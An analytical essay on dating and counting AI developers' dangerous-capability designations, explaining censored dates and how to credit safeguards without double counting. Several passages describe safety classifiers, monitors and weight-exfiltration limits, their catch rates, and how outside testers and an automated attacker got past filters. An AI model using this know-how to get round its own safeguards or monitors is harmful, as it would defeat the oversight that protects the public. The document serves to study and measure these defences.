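If a developer rules out a dangerous capability in one model but cannot rule it out in a later one, the record gives an earliest date for that capability but no latest date. Statisticians call such an observation censored. For example, when a medical study ends while some patients are still healthy, researchers know only that any illness must come after the last check-up.

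The rule applies only to a developer's most capable models. Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4 on the day it designated Claude Opus 4, and cleared Claude Haiku 4.5 five months later. Neither clearance changes the earliest date, because a stronger model was already on sale.

Coding the two 2025 events this way gives the following:

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 22 May 2025 | 17 July 2025 |
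| Threshold | CBRN-3 | High, biology and chemistry |
| Verdict | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Kind of evidence | Planning trial with novices, long virology tasks, expert red-teaming | Question sets, outside assessment by SecureBio, ratings by seven experts |
| Previous verdict | Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3, February 2025 | o3 below High, April 2025 |
| Earliest date of crossing | After February 2025 | After April 2025, if OpenAI was right about o3 |
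| Latest date of crossing | None | None |

The earliest date at which Anthropic's models could have crossed the threshold is fairly certain, since its policy required it to show that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below. Claude Opus 4, its next major release, was therefore the first model it sold that could have crossed, on 22 May 2025. The earliest date for OpenAI is less certain. If OpenAI should not have cleared o3, as Zach Stein-Perlman argued, the date moves back to whichever earlier model it cleared on better grounds.

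Neither company's later statements establish a date by which the threshold had been crossed. The laboratory trial suggests that the crossing probably came after mid-2025, but the trial could not rule out a doubling of novices' success, so an earlier crossing remains possible.

It is therefore a mistake to use the designation date as the date a model crossed the threshold. For Claude Opus 4, the designation date is only the earliest possible date of the crossing. Anyone who made this mistake for many models would consistently date the arrival of dangerous capability too early.

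The error is harder to predict when someone measures the time between thresholds. OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026 and named one as Critical on 1 September, almost seven months later. That gap looks like an estimate of the time it takes to get from one level to the next.

But the February date is precautionary, so the first model truly at the High level may have come later. It cannot have come after Astra, because a model at the Critical level is also above High. If OpenAI was right that its models before February were below High, the true gap is at most seven months, and progress may have been much faster. The verdicts alone do not exclude a gap of zero, though it is implausible that Astra crossed both thresholds at once.

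The time between two precautionary designations can be longer or shorter than the time between models actually reaching the two thresholds. Suppose, with invented dates, that a developer could not rule out in month 0 that its models had reached a lower threshold, and demonstrated in month 12 that they had. It could not rule out a higher threshold in month 15, and demonstrated that one in month 18. The designations are 15 months apart and the demonstrations six. If sound tests had ruled out each threshold just before its designation, the true gap could be anything from three months (12 to 15) to 18 months (0 to 18).

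A model's several dates can also cause confusion. Astra existed before 7 August, OpenAI announced its finding on 1 September, and the first customers got access from 3 September. To work out what a developer's own staff could have misused, a reader needs the date by which the model existed. For the public, the reader needs the release date and the version released.

### A designation is also a defensive event

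When a developer designates a model, it puts the model it tested behind several layers of protection, which changes what people can get from that model.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse help with weapons and to give only general answers on research with dangerous uses. A fast classifier checks every conversation for biological content and passes anything it finds to a slower monitor, which reasons about whether the answer would be dangerous and can block it. OpenAI also bans users who seek help with weapons, and in extreme cases may tell the police.

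OpenAI published success rates for each layer. On hard requests written by experienced testers with relevant doctorates, the trained model gave a safe answer 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, which OpenAI had not designated. The classifier caught 96% of biological content, and the monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous answers in a difficult test set.

By a rough calculation, the trained model would answer about 121 of 1,000 hard requests unsafely. The classifier and the monitor together would catch 0.96 × 0.838, or 80%, of those answers, leaving about 24. These figures come from different test sets, and an answer that gets past one layer may be unusually likely to get past the next, so the real number could be higher. An attacker can also keep trying. Still, a score for the underlying model clearly overstates what an ordinary user could get from the product.

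The safeguards also hinder legitimate users. About 35% of what the monitor flagged in its difficult test set was harmless, because OpenAI preferred blocking too much to blocking too little. OpenAI planned a trusted access programme that would give vetted biodefence and life-science researchers a less restricted version.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are similar in design and use the classifiers and monitoring already described. Anthropic aimed them at long sequences of weapons-related help rather than single, commonly available facts. To protect the model weights, it also limited how quickly data can leave its secure systems. The weights are very large, so at a low enough speed stealing them would take a long time, and unusual traffic would give security staff a chance to step in. The company called these limits preliminary.

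A thief who steals a model's weights gets the model without its filters. A designation therefore protects against both customers who misuse the product and thieves who take the model. Evidence about the filters does not help in judging the risk from theft.

Since June 2026, Anthropic's product names have reflected the difference between the model that is tested and the one the public uses. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are built on the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to the general public and passes requests on sensitive topics to another Claude model, while selected partners use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity and biology. The same test results describe both products, even though they differ greatly in what they would let an attacker do.

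Anthropic has some evidence of how large the difference is, though in cybersecurity and not biology. It built an automated attacker that tried, over hundreds of steps, to get various models to carry out realistic hacking tasks. The attacker completed most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, but only 5% with Fable 5, a more capable model behind stronger filters. Anthropic ran this test itself, and outside testers got past a similar set of filters on several simpler tasks and, after five days of adapting their method, on one realistic task. Still, the result shows that a more capable model can give the public less help with hacking.

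Developers sometimes restrict access to a model for reasons other than a designation. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners so that they could find security flaws before attackers did, and it said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. Counting every limited release as a danger signal would therefore misclassify this one.

### Avoiding a double count

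Counting designations cannot show the balance between offence and defence. Suppose attackers gained a point whenever a model reached a threshold, and defenders gained one whenever a developer added safeguards. Every designation triggers safeguards, so each would add a point to both sides, and the score would always be even, whether the safeguards worked perfectly or not at all.

A subtler error is to confuse the unprotected model with the public version, which has safeguards. Suppose 10 in 1,000 novices would succeed at some dangerous task without AI, and 20 in 1,000 would succeed with the unprotected model. If safeguards prevent 90% of the extra successes, 11 in 1,000 would succeed with the public version.

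| | Successes per 1,000 novices | Change from no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 10 | |
| Unprotected model | 20 | +10 |
| Public version | 11 | +1 |

The capability adds 10 to attackers' score and the safeguards subtract 9, for a net gain of 1. Measuring offence with the public version gives +1, because that version already includes the safeguards. Subtracting 9 again would count the safeguards twice and give −8, leading to the false conclusion that AI had made attackers worse off.

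Participants in OpenAI's quiz for novices used ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on. A researcher could therefore easily count the safeguards' effect twice, by recording the participants' small gains as the model's offensive capability and the safeguards as a separate defensive gain.

A few rules avoid these errors:

1. Use the underlying model as the unit. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 count once for capability, and their safeguards need separate entries.
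2. Record a precautionary verdict as a range of possible dates, with no latest date. Only a demonstration supports the statement that attackers gained a capability.
3. If a designation carries over from an earlier model without relevant new tests, such as the one for Claude Opus 4.1, add nothing for offence.
4. Measure offence on the version without safeguards, and measure defence by how much less help the protected version gives on the same tasks. If only the public version has a score, it already combines the two.
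5. Date a safeguard from the day it began to work. OpenAI had early versions of its biological protections on o3 before any designation, and Anthropic tested its classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7.
6. Give credit for a safeguard only against the people it affects. Filters do nothing about stolen weights, models that others release openly, or vetted customers who have permission to bypass them.
7. Keep the wording of the threshold with each verdict, and start a new series when the wording changes.

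Under these rules, Claude Opus 4 gets two entries. The offence entry is that Anthropic's models may have crossed the CBRN-3 threshold after February 2025, and that tests of the unprotected model showed real gains in written planning. The defence entry is that real-time filters, wider monitoring and stronger protection of the weights were in place on 22 May 2025, with no published figure for how much they reduced a novice's chances of success.

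Both entries also need an end date. Anthropic has since retired Claude Opus 4, so customers can no longer use it. If the company kept the model's weights, they would still be useful to a thief.
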